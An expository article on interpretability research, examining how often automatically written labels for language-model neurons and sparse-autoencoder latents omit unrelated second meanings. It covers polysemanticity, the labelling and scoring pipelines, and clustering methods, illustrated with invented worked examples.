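# How often neurons and sparse dictionary latents carry second meanings that their labels omit

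## Neurons, dictionary latents and what counts as a second meaning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. To make each prediction, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what such networks compute, give the units that produce these numbers short labels such as "legal terms" or "names of rivers". There are far too many units for people to label, so another language model usually writes the labels from text excerpts that activate each unit strongly.

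Many units respond to more than one thing. A unit labeled "names of rivers" might respond just as strongly to chess openings, and anyone relying on the label to monitor or edit the model would not expect that. Estimates of how often labels omit a second meaning depend on what counts as a unit and as a second meaning.

### What a neuron computes

Current language models are mostly transformers, stacks of blocks that read from and add to a running vector for each token, the residual stream. In each block an attention layer moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on every token separately. In the notation of Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, slightly simplified, the MLP does this:

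$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(h) + b_{\text{in}}\big), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{out}}\,a + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $\gamma$ rescales it, and the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ hold learned weights. The function $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately and pushes negative values towards zero. A neuron is one coordinate of $a$, and its activation is the value of that coordinate on a given token. In effect, the neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream's coordinates and, where the sum is large, adds its own fixed vector back to the stream in proportion.

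*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies a newer model design in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate. The product can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so some researchers count the two signs, or poles, of a neuron separately.

Coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in this sense, although some studies call them that. No nonlinearity acts on them one at a time, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave much the same model, and there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. The function $\sigma$ does act on each neuron separately, so rotating the space of neurons would generally change the model. This is why people hoped that individual neurons would be interpretable.

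### Why unrelated inputs share a neuron

Neurons are often unreadable, at least at first sight, because they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, a property called polysemanticity. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Towards Monosemanticity* to introduce the same problem in language models, where many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated text. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the early layers of the Pythia models that fire on long lists of word sequences with nothing obvious in common.

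The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. By using these, a network can represent $n > d$ features of its input, though the features then interfere with one another. Gurnee and colleagues explain why this interference can do little harm. Suppose two features share a neuron and each occurs independently on a fraction $p$ of tokens. Exactly one of them is present with probability $2p(1-p)$, and both with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.001$, that is about one token in 500 for exactly one feature and one in a million for both. The network can handle single occurrences fairly easily by distinguishing strong activations from weak ones. Joint occurrences are much harder to handle but very rare. Some features never occur together,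 since a token cannot complete both "social security" and "prime factors".

Polysemanticity is an observation about one neuron, while superposition is a claim about a whole layer, though people often use the words interchangeably. Establishing superposition requires finding more features than the layer has dimensions. If superposition holds, some neurons must be polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. For example, if a layer has two features and two neurons, and each feature lies along a diagonal between the neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Similarly, a network can multiply two inputs, $x$ and $y$, using the identity $xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$. A neuron that helps compute $(x+y)^2$ will fire when either input is large, so it appears to have two meanings even though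 the problem has only two dimensions.

So refuting superposition would not by itself show that every neuron has one meaning. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong account of InceptionV1. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, had helped to find the circuit that introduced the idea. Cammarata instead blames architectural faults that made the later layers overflow, and weak tools for examining those layers. With an improved architecture and no change in model size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. This is strong evidence about one family of image models, but it doesn't establish how many neurons in a given language model have a second meaning.

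### Sparse dictionaries

While superposition was the accepted diagnosis, the natural remedy was to stop reading neurons and learn a better set of units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give its equations as

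$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad a = \text{Act}(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into $d$ scores, the function Act sets most of them to zero, and the decoder builds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from the rest. Each entry of $a$ is a latent. In the ReLU version, Act replaces negative scores with zero, and training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$, where the second term penalises every active latent. The Top-K version keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero.

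The width of such a dictionary is its number of latents, $d$, which is usually larger than the number of coordinates in $x$. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. A dictionary with a width of 32,768 and an L0 of 50 uses about 0.15% of its latents on an average token.

A transcoder has the same sparse hidden layer as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, rather than to reconstruct the activations it receives.

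These equations do not guarantee that each latent has only one meaning. A ReLU latent is active whenever the input vector lies on one side of a flat boundary, so any two groups of texts on that side activate the same latent. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single ReLU latent can isolate a concept exactly only if the convex hull of the concept's instances (the smallest convex region around them) does not overlap the convex hull of everything else. Real concepts may not meet this condition. The question of second meanings therefore applies to latents as much as to neurons, and "unit" can refer to either.

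### Related and unrelated senses

Here, a sense of a unit is a set of inputs that activate it and share one describable meaning. A simple way to look for senses is to collect texts that activate the unit, group them by similarity, and ask what each group has in common. A unit with several groups is not necessarily polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron faceted if its groups share a wider meaning, as with a cutlery neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons. They call it polysemantic if its groups have no shared meaning, as with a neuron that responds to dice and poetry.

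The distinction matters for labels. "Cutlery" covers all three facets, but no comparable word covers both dice and poetry. The label "dice" therefore leaves poetry as an undocumented sense, meaning an unrelated sense that the label neither names nor covers.

Deciding whether two meanings are related takes judgement, and Gurnee and colleagues say that their definition is subjective. A lenient reader can count dice and poetry as one meaning, because both are pastimes, and a strict reader can count table knives and weapons as two.

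How strong an activation must be to count is a judgement too. Cammarata describes a *Titanic* neuron that also activates weakly for other voyages and for steam engines of the period. Tigges and colleagues have some evidence that weak activations can be treated as noise: when they removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. But the cut-off varies between models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed 23 open models the same rise in loss and found that Google's Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5 and 37.9% of their neurons on each token. A second meaning found at moderate activations may therefore matter in only some models.

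A unit that responds to "bank" in texts about both lenders and rivers is a borderline case. It has two meanings if we count the senses of the word, but Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) argue in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that it may have only one, because it may represent the word itself before the model has separated the senses. Using 407 ambiguous words and nine models, they compared activations for pairs of sentences that shared a word but not a meaning with pairs that shared a meaning but not a word. Shared words produced more overlap in every model. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest, the similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. The effect also appears in sparse autoencoders, where 18 to 36% of the latents active on such words barely distinguish the senses.

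Suppose a unit responds to the word *bank* in two senses, but its label says only "financial institutions". If "the word *bank*" counts as a single meaning, the label is too narrow but omits no second meaning. If each sense of the word counts separately, the label omits one. Either way, the label misleads readers who rely on it.

The other case concerns what a unit does rather than what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, text about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated label, which describes when it activates, does not mention John. "Places where John comes next" would describe the inputs well, but only someone who looked at the text that follows would see this.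 Cammarata reports the same problem with the *Titanic* neuron, whose stray activations often came before the word "boat", while the labelling tool looked only at earlier text. If the John neuron also fired before other Johns, it would be better counted as having one sense. If it fired only for the tool and the evangelist, it would look more like two memorised facts that share an answer.

### Concepts that people lack

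A unit might track a single concept for which its readers have no word. If a unit responds to tomatoes, tobacco and belladonna, a botanist would recognize the nightshade family, but someone who knows no botany would see a food, a drug and a poison. Zhang and colleagues state formally that the set of inputs that activates a unit is itself a concept, and that a unit is polysemantic only relative to the human vocabulary. The forum post *polysemanticity is a misnomer* makes a similar case for language models. It argues that their units often hold one abstract but coherent idea, which combines with others to form specific ideas such as klezmer.

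Even the cat-and-car neuron is now disputed. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* presents the older view that, as far as anyone can tell, the neuron responds to no feature that cats and cars share. Cammarata now holds that it responds to a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford University dismisses Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch.

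In a better-measured example, Zhang and colleagues searched 36 autoencoders for latents that track a word's first letter. They found a close match for only 5% of autoencoder-letter pairs. The latent for *b* also activated on "getBean" and "listBox", and its concept seemed to be something like "this letter near the start", which has no word of its own. A rule describing this latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so an ordinary check on held-out tokens would have passed the rule.

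Without limits, the objection would apply to any pair of meanings. Any two sets have a union, so if every union counted as a concept, dice and poetry would together form one. The objection is interesting only where evidence could count against it.

New inputs can help test whether a single feature, such as a V shape, explains why a neuron responds to both cats and cars. If it does, the neuron should respond to a V-shaped object that is neither a cat nor a car, and should not respond to a cat photographed from behind. A description that only joins two lists with "or" makes no such predictions.

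Tracing a neuron's circuits can also help show whether it has a second meaning. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, split polysemantic neurons in vision models according to the circuits that drive each sense. Separate inputs are weak evidence on their own, since knives and forks could also reach a cutlery neuron by separate routes. How later layers use the output seems to be stronger evidence. If they treat it identically in both contexts, the model's computation does not distinguish the two apparent senses, but it does if they use other information to determine which sense applies. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a neuron that represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels, with the surrounding context determining which is meant. Tigges and colleagues trace circuits in both directions and sort each neuron's activations into "modes" according to their role. They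 found a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode, and they grant that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

A unit's history is harder to interpret. Cammarata watched a neuron that detected the letters "iy" come to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, so the combination is not arbitrary, but a reader who sees only "iy" and "do it yourself" still needs both in the label. Finding the same combination in several models is also inconclusive. Gong (2026), in *Signal in the Noise*, found that interference patterns shared by two small models could steer much larger ones, which is evidence against purely random packing. But two models could pair the same unrelated features because those features never occur together.

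Finally, people might learn the missing concept. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes how Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters solve puzzles that embodied concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, but it was difficult to judge how completely they had understood the concepts. No one will run such lessons for millions of units, so in practice a count of senses includes only those that human readers, or models standing in for them, can recognise.

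### Three quantities

With a rule for senses in place, the problem of incomplete labels comes down to three numbers. Let $S$ mean that a labelled unit has at least two unrelated senses, and $M$ that its label misses at least one of them. Then

$$P(S \text{ and } M) = P(S) \times P(M \mid S)$$

$P(S)$ is the share of labelled units with several senses, and $P(M \mid S)$ is the share of those units whose label misses a sense. Their product is the undocumented rate, the share of all labelled units that have a sense missing from their label.

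The following figures are invented.

| Invented example | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled units | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Units with several senses | 2,000 | 500 |
| Of these, label misses a sense | 1,500 | 450 |
| $P(S)$ | 20% | 5% |
| $P(M \mid S)$ | 75% | 90% |
| Undocumented rate | 15% | 4.5% |

Among units with several senses, B's labels omit a sense more often than the other set's. Across all units, though, a label picked at random is less than a third as likely to omit one in B. The 90% figure applies only to B's units with several senses, and it is twenty times the rate of bad labels in B as a whole.

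The two factors can be multiplied only if they refer to the same population of units and use the same rule for what counts as a sense. If one study estimates $P(S)$ on a random sample of neurons and another measures missed senses on latents chosen because they looked messy, the product of their results doesn't describe any set of units. The rule for senses also affects both factors. A lenient rule that treats knives and forks as separate senses will raise $P(S)$, and it may lower $P(M \mid S)$ because a label like "cutlery" covers both.

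### Rates per unit and rates by use

The undocumented rate gives every unit one vote, but units differ enormously in how often they are active. Let $f_i$ be the fraction of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, and let $u_i$ be 1 if it has an undocumented sense and 0 if not. Over $N$ latents, the rate per unit and the rate weighted by use are

$$R_{\text{unit}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i, \qquad R_{\text{use}} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,u_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

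The sum $\sum_i f_i$ is simply the dictionary's L0.

The two rates can differ widely. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 9,900 of dictionary A's latents are each active on 0.1% of tokens and the other 100 are each active on 20%. L0 is then 9.9 + 20 = 29.9. If all 100 frequent latents and 1,400 of the rare ones have an undocumented sense, the rate per unit is 15%, but the rate by use is 21.4 / 29.9, or about 72%. If all 1,500 are rare latents, the rate per unit is still 15%, but the rate by use is 1.5 / 29.9, or about 5%.

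Some frequently active latents have doubtful labels. Ait Hou and Hwa identified one among roughly 32,000 latents in an autoencoder for the small model GPT-2. Neuronpedia, a public database, labels it "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". The latent is active on 47.5% of all inputs and hardly distinguishes the senses of 232 ambiguous words, among them *foot*, *church* and *kick*. Ait Hou and Hwa take it to encode word form, which is hard to reconcile with so many different words, but the label is wrong whether or not they are right. This latent would barely affect a rate that counts every unit equally, but it could outweigh hundreds of rare latents in a rate weighted by how often each unit is active.

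Even a rate by use counts units, and a frequently active unit may show its undocumented meaning only once in a thousand activations. A rate per activation is lower still, and it can measure something different. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't count a neuron that contributes one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another, although its label may well mention only the first.

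## How an automated label loses a second meaning

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. The correct label is clearly "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles", so the case is convenient to follow through the usual labelling procedure. If the stored label is only "mentions of Socrates", Los Angeles is an undocumented sense.

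*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this labelling procedure for neurons. A program runs a large body of text through the model, records where a unit fires and selects some of the excerpts. A language model, the explainer, reads these excerpts and writes a short description. Another model, the scorer, uses the description to predict how the unit behaves on other text, and the label's score measures how well those predictions match the unit's actual behaviour. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the procedure to sparse autoencoders, on a scale too large for people to check the labels. In July 2024, EleutherAI put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents at $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

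Suppose 80% of the excerpts that activate the latent mention Socrates and 20% mention Los Angeles. Suppose also that Socrates tends to activate it more strongly, so Los Angeles makes up only 10% of the excerpts that activate it most strongly.

### Choosing the examples

The dominant method, according to Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, is to show the explainer a unit's top examples, the excerpts on which it is most active. If a sense makes up a share $q$ of the strongest excerpts and the explainer sees $n$ of them, the chance that none of them shows the sense is

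$$P(\text{sense absent}) = (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.1$ and ten excerpts, the chance that none of them shows the Los Angeles meaning is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. In those cases, no explainer, however capable, could identify that meaning from the excerpts.

| Share of the strongest excerpts, $q$ | 10 excerpts | 20 excerpts | 40 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
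| 10% | 35% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 11% | 1.2% | 0.01% |

The formula optimistically assumes that the excerpts are independent draws. If three of the ten come from the same biography of Socrates, they provide little more information than one would. Even one excerpt about Los Angeles may not be enough, since an explainer given nine excerpts about Socrates and one about the city could reasonably treat the city as noise. The chance of getting at most one Los Angeles excerpt in ten is about 74%.

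More excerpts help only if the second sense produces some of the strongest activations. If Los Angeles always activates the latent at half the strength of Socrates, and the text mentions Socrates often enough, $q$ is zero and a longer list of top examples will never include Los Angeles. The usual remedy is quantile sampling, which draws excerpts from the whole range of activations. Bricken and colleagues used 49 excerpts chosen this way. EleutherAI compared several ways of choosing excerpts and found that top examples gave narrow labels, which did worse on the rest of the range than labels written from an even sample. Part of that advantage arose because EleutherAI also tested the labels on excerpts from the whole range, but that is the relevant test for a missing sense.

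Some current pipelines combine top-activating excerpts with excerpts sampled from across the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the range. Los Angeles accounts for 20% of all the activating excerpts, so the chance that it is missing from the 20 quartile excerpts is at most $0.8^{20}$, or 1.2%. (The chance is lower if the Los Angeles excerpts are concentrated in one quarter.) A sense that accounts for 1% of activations would be missing about 82% of the time. Quantile sampling therefore works well for common but weak senses and does little for rare ones. It also adds more of the weakest activations, which EleutherAI found harder to explain and less related to what the latent seems to represent.

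All of these calculations take the text corpus as given, but Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a unit's apparent meaning can depend heavily on the corpus. They took BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked for the sentences that most activated individual units in four corpora. In questions from the website Quora, unit 221 responded to people asking what a song means. In Wikipedia passages its top sentences opened with a date, and in novels they described someone taking an object out of a bag or pocket. Anyone who looked at only one corpus would have given the unit a clear and confident label that missed the other patterns. Across the four corpora, the units they examined showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

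That figure doesn't estimate how many senses a neuron has, because the units were coordinates of the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a whole sentence, not neurons in an MLP block. Random directions in the same space also gave much the same result. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 27 of 33 sets of top sentences for random directions, compared with 20 of 25 for single coordinates. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that each corpus occupies its own region of the space and neighbouring sentences resemble one another, so the extreme sentences of any corpus will look coherent in almost any direction. The warning about the choice of text still applies to newer models. A labeller who uses a corpus of philosophy lectures would call Zhang and Wang's latent a Socrates latent, and one who uses local news from California would call it a Los Angeles latent.

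### Writing one description

When the excerpts given to the explainer show both senses, its explanation depends partly on how the prompt presents the task. Bills and colleagues listed each token with its activation beside it. EleutherAI puts marks around the tokens that activate the unit most. For example, an explainer given three sentences with marks around "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" can label the unit as responding to idioms. In one version of the prompt, the explainer lists a few activating tokens, then the general features that the excerpts share, and then writes an explanation.

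That wording implies that the excerpts share something. Given six mentions of Socrates and four of Los Angeles, an explainer has three obvious options. It can describe the majority and ignore the rest, as in "mentions of Socrates". It can look for something that covers both, such as "well-known proper names". Or it can write "mentions of Socrates or of Los Angeles", which is correct but doesn't fit a request for shared features.

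The label "well-known proper names" is hard to score when counting undocumented senses. It technically covers Los Angeles, but it also covers Plato, Chicago and thousands of other names that leave the latent inactive, so a reader would not learn from it that the latent responds to Los Angeles in particular. A strict count should probably treat such a label as documenting neither sense. If a count accepts any label broad enough to cover both senses, the rate of missing senses will fall as labels get vaguer.

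Vague labels seem to be common. Liu and Deng describe the usual output as broad summaries of the text around the activations. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) make the same criticism in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* and add that the labels don't account for polysemanticity. *SAGE* (2025) attributes this fault to labelling in a single pass. EleutherAI tried to improve labels by adding step-by-step reasoning, the size of each activation and the tokens that a latent makes more likely, but none of these raised scores significantly. The explainer tended to focus on irrelevant details and produce vaguer labels.

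Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi instead changed the format of the explanations, splitting each one into separate components that their explainer refines step by step along the branches of a tree. They report that this produces better explanations. The format matters more than the search here, because a label with several components can include a second meaning such as Los Angeles.

### Scoring the label

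A label that omits a sense ought to do badly when someone tests it. There are three common tests.

In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced, the scorer uses the label to predict the unit's activation on every token of some text. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In detection, the scorer decides whether the unit fires anywhere in an excerpt. Fuzzing is similar, but some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer decides whether those tokens fit the label. EleutherAI's version of detection uses 50 activating excerpts, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random excerpts in which the latent is inactive.

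Researchers often report detection and fuzzing as balanced accuracy, which averages the scorer's success on the two kinds of excerpt:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{yes} \mid \text{active}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{inactive})\big)$$

Suppose a label covers a share $p$ of the activating excerpts and is otherwise perfect. The scorer says yes to that share and wrongly says no to the rest, so the first term is $p$. It says no to every inactive excerpt, so the second term is 1. Therefore

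$$\text{BA} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

The label "mentions of Socrates" covers 80% of the activating excerpts and scores 0.90. It would score 0.75 if the two senses were equally common. Discarding every label that scores below 0.80 still leaves labels that miss up to 40% of a unit's activating excerpts.

Real scorers also make mistakes, and these are hard to tell from missing senses. Let the scorer say yes to a fraction $t$ of the active excerpts that the label covers, and to a fraction $f$ of all other excerpts. The same calculation then gives

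$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + p\,(t-f)\big)$$

The score depends only on the product of $p$ and $t-f$. A label that covers both senses scores 0.90 if the scorer is right 90% of the time ($t = 0.9$, $f = 0.1$). The label that omits Los Angeles also scores 0.90 if the scorer makes no errors.

Simulation is even more forgiving when the missing sense is weak. Suppose the scorer predicts activations on Socrates exactly and predicts zero everywhere else, and let $s$ be the strength of the latent's response to Los Angeles relative to its response to Socrates. If the latent rarely fires, the correlation is approximately

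$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,s^2}}$$

With $p = 0.8$ this is about 0.89 when both senses are equally strong and 0.97 when Los Angeles is half as strong. Actual simulation scores are far lower. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports an average of 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, so a loss of 0.03 would be too small to distinguish from the other errors.

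The choice of test excerpts can remove even this penalty. If a test takes its activating excerpts only from the top, Los Angeles makes up 10% of them rather than 20%, and the incomplete label scores 0.95. If Los Angeles never reaches the top, the label scores 1, because neither the explainer nor the scorer is shown a Los Angeles excerpt. Chen found a more direct overlap in EleutherAI's current labelling software, which resets its random seed between drawing excerpts for the explainer and for the test. As a result, the explainer had already been shown 10 of the 50 test excerpts for every latent.

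Zhang and Wang devised their example to show what happens when a test draws text entirely at random. The latent fires on 0.01% of tokens. Twenty random excerpts of 32 tokens contain 640 tokens, so there is about a 94% chance that the latent doesn't fire in any of them. If it doesn't, a scorer that always predicts "does not fire" is right every time, and the label "mentions of Socrates" looks perfect, as would any other label that matches none of the excerpts. Los Angeles accounts for 0.002% of tokens, so a test would need roughly 1,100 such excerpts to have an even chance of including one mention. Detection avoids this problem by deliberately including activating excerpts. So does Zhang and Wang's DAME test, in which a model ranks excerpts by how strongly they activate the latent.

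Most tests still draw their inactive excerpts from random text. By definition, the neuron or latent doesn't fire on these excerpts, so they can't reveal a missing sense. They can reveal only that a label is too broad, and they are a weak check even for that. If the label "ancient Greek philosophers" were too broad, 20 random excerpts would very likely not mention Plato or Aristotle, so the scorer would have no chance to wrongly predict activation on such a mention.

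### How much a score depends on the test

The scores on public labels have further problems. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 randomly chosen latents in an autoencoder for GPT-2. Each run has 20 activating excerpts and five inactive ones. In such a run, failing on the four excerpts that mention Los Angeles would lower the incomplete label's score by 0.10, and so would a single mistake on an inactive excerpt.

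Chen's main finding is that the correct answers can mostly be predicted from where Neuronpedia places the marks in its excerpts, without using the label. Neuronpedia cuts each activating excerpt to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which falls on the middle token in 91.3% of them, and the middle token is almost always marked. Inactive excerpts have no active tokens, so the program marks arbitrary ones. It resets its random seed each time, so it marks the same positions in every inactive excerpt, and these almost never include the middle. Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the labels.

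The first of these figures is somewhat uncertain. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code and had to infer which version, and therefore which seed, Neuronpedia had used. If the marks on inactive excerpts fall at random positions instead, the rule scores 0.880 and beats the models on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is consistent with chance. Another rule only counts the marks, so its score of 0.969 does not depend on their positions. Inactive excerpts have 3.6 marks on average, and activating ones have 1.9.

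Chen did not show that the language models use these patterns. Only 16 excerpts for each scorer could answer the question, and on those the models rarely followed the position of the mark. It is still unknown whether they respond to the number of marks. In a separate test with a commercial scoring model and 49 latents, Chen also did not show that the middle-token pattern changes which labels rank highest. That model did use the labels on excerpts without the pattern, where its simulation score was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 after Chen shuffled them among latents.

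So the scores carry some information, but their level is hard to interpret. The middle-token rule would earn the same 0.979 whether the label was "Socrates", "Socrates or Los Angeles" or "recipes", so a high score on such excerpts is no evidence that a label is complete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result using a different method. Autoencoders that keep some of their parts random score 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained ones.

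Scores for the same latent also vary a great deal from one run to another. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the corpus, the random draw of activating excerpts, the explainer and the wording of the explanation, using autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They measured how consistent the scores were with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between latents:

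$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

An ICC near 1 means that a latent keeps its score when the conditions change, and one near 0 means that its score under one set of conditions doesn't predict its score under another. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the excerpts, simulation had an ICC of about zero in both models. Detection reached 0.178 in Pythia and 0.071 in Apertus, and fuzzing reached 0.349 and 0.162. Detection was much more stable when they changed the explainer (0.747 and 0.846) or paraphrased the explanation (0.824 and 0.926). Fuzzing had low ICCs even when they only paraphrased the explanation (0.240 and 0.267).

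The four settings together accounted for more of the variance than the type of autoencoder did, on every measure and in both models. For simulation on Pythia, the draw alone accounted for 59% and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Most of this variation is not visible in averages. Mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, while the ten best-scoring latents under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance. The study used one scorer model, one layer of each language model and at most 267 latents per condition, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere.

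Second meanings could cause some of this instability. The label "mentions of Socrates" scores very well on a draw that contains only Socrates and badly on one that contains six mentions of Los Angeles. But scores could vary just as much for a latent with one meaning and a few unclear excerpts, so an unstable score is at most a reason to look at the excerpts. Comparing labels from different runs can't replace that check, since van der Ben and colleagues found that the explanations stayed similar in wording even when their scores changed substantially.

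### Looking for counterexamples

A more promising approach is to search for text that would prove a label wrong. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the 2023 announcement of the original method, reports that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. It also reports that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised the explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

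Most later work of this kind looks for text that resembles what the label describes but doesn't activate the latent. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi choose non-activating sentences that are similar to the activating ones, and report that these falsify explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses excerpts that don't activate the latent but do activate another latent with a similar decoder vector. EleutherAI tried something close to this in 2024, after concluding that random counterexamples were too weak a test.

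Such excerpts are useful for exposing labels that are too broad. The label "well-known proper names" would fail on a sentence about Plato, but "mentions of Socrates" would pass because it correctly excludes Plato and the test includes nothing about Los Angeles. If explainers revise their labels only in response to these near misses, the labels will become narrower, which could make missing senses more common.

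To expose a missing sense, a test needs the opposite kind of counterexample: text that falls outside the label but still activates the unit. Generation scoring, a test that EleutherAI describes, doesn't provide this. A model writes new sentences that fit the label, and the score is the number that activate the latent. Every sentence about Socrates would activate it, so the incomplete label would get a perfect score. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to write inputs that fall outside the label and still activate the latent. Such inputs can expose a missing sense, but the model needs some idea of what to try. It might well find that a supposed reasoning latent also activates on ordinary text containing words like "therefore", but a label about Socrates would give it no reason to try text about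 Los Angeles.

Existing tests may already contain evidence of the second meaning. A scorer given the label "mentions of Socrates" and 20 activating excerpts should reject the four about Los Angeles, and anyone who read those four together would see what the label omits. In the balanced accuracy score, the four rejections appear only as a loss of 0.10. Neuronpedia's stored runs keep the text of every excerpt with the scorer's verdict, so the rejected excerpts remain available to read.

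## Counting the meanings of single neurons in different model families

Reading the excerpts that a scorer rejected can show that one label is incomplete, but there are too many neurons for people to read the excerpts for each. To estimate how many neurons have several senses, researchers therefore use a clustering program to sort the material into groups, and count each group as one sense. The count depends on what the program sorts and on how different two items must be before it separates them.

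### Grouping texts by what made the neuron fire

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, groups texts according to which parts of the input made the neuron fire. Foote's neuron embedding lists the separate products that make up the neuron's weighted sum:

$$e = h \odot w, \qquad \sum_i e_i = w \cdot h$$

Here $h$ is the vector that enters the MLP block at the token where the neuron fires, $w$ holds the neuron's input weights, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. The distance between two texts $a$ and $b$ is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

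$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{e_a \cdot e_b}{\|e_a\|\,\|e_b\|}$$

For example, let $w = (1, 1, 0)$, and let two texts produce the vectors $(4, 0, 5)$ and $(0, 4, 5)$. Both give a weighted sum of 4, so the neuron fires equally on both. The vectors have a cosine distance of only 0.39, because they share a large third entry, which has zero weight. Multiplying by $w$ removes that entry and gives the neuron embeddings $(4, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 4, 0)$, which have a distance of 1 because a different entry made the neuron fire on each text.

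Neuron embeddings also seem to help in a real model. Across all the neurons of GPT-2 Small, Foote's switch from plain vectors to neuron embeddings reduced the typical distance within a cluster from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the typical distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73.

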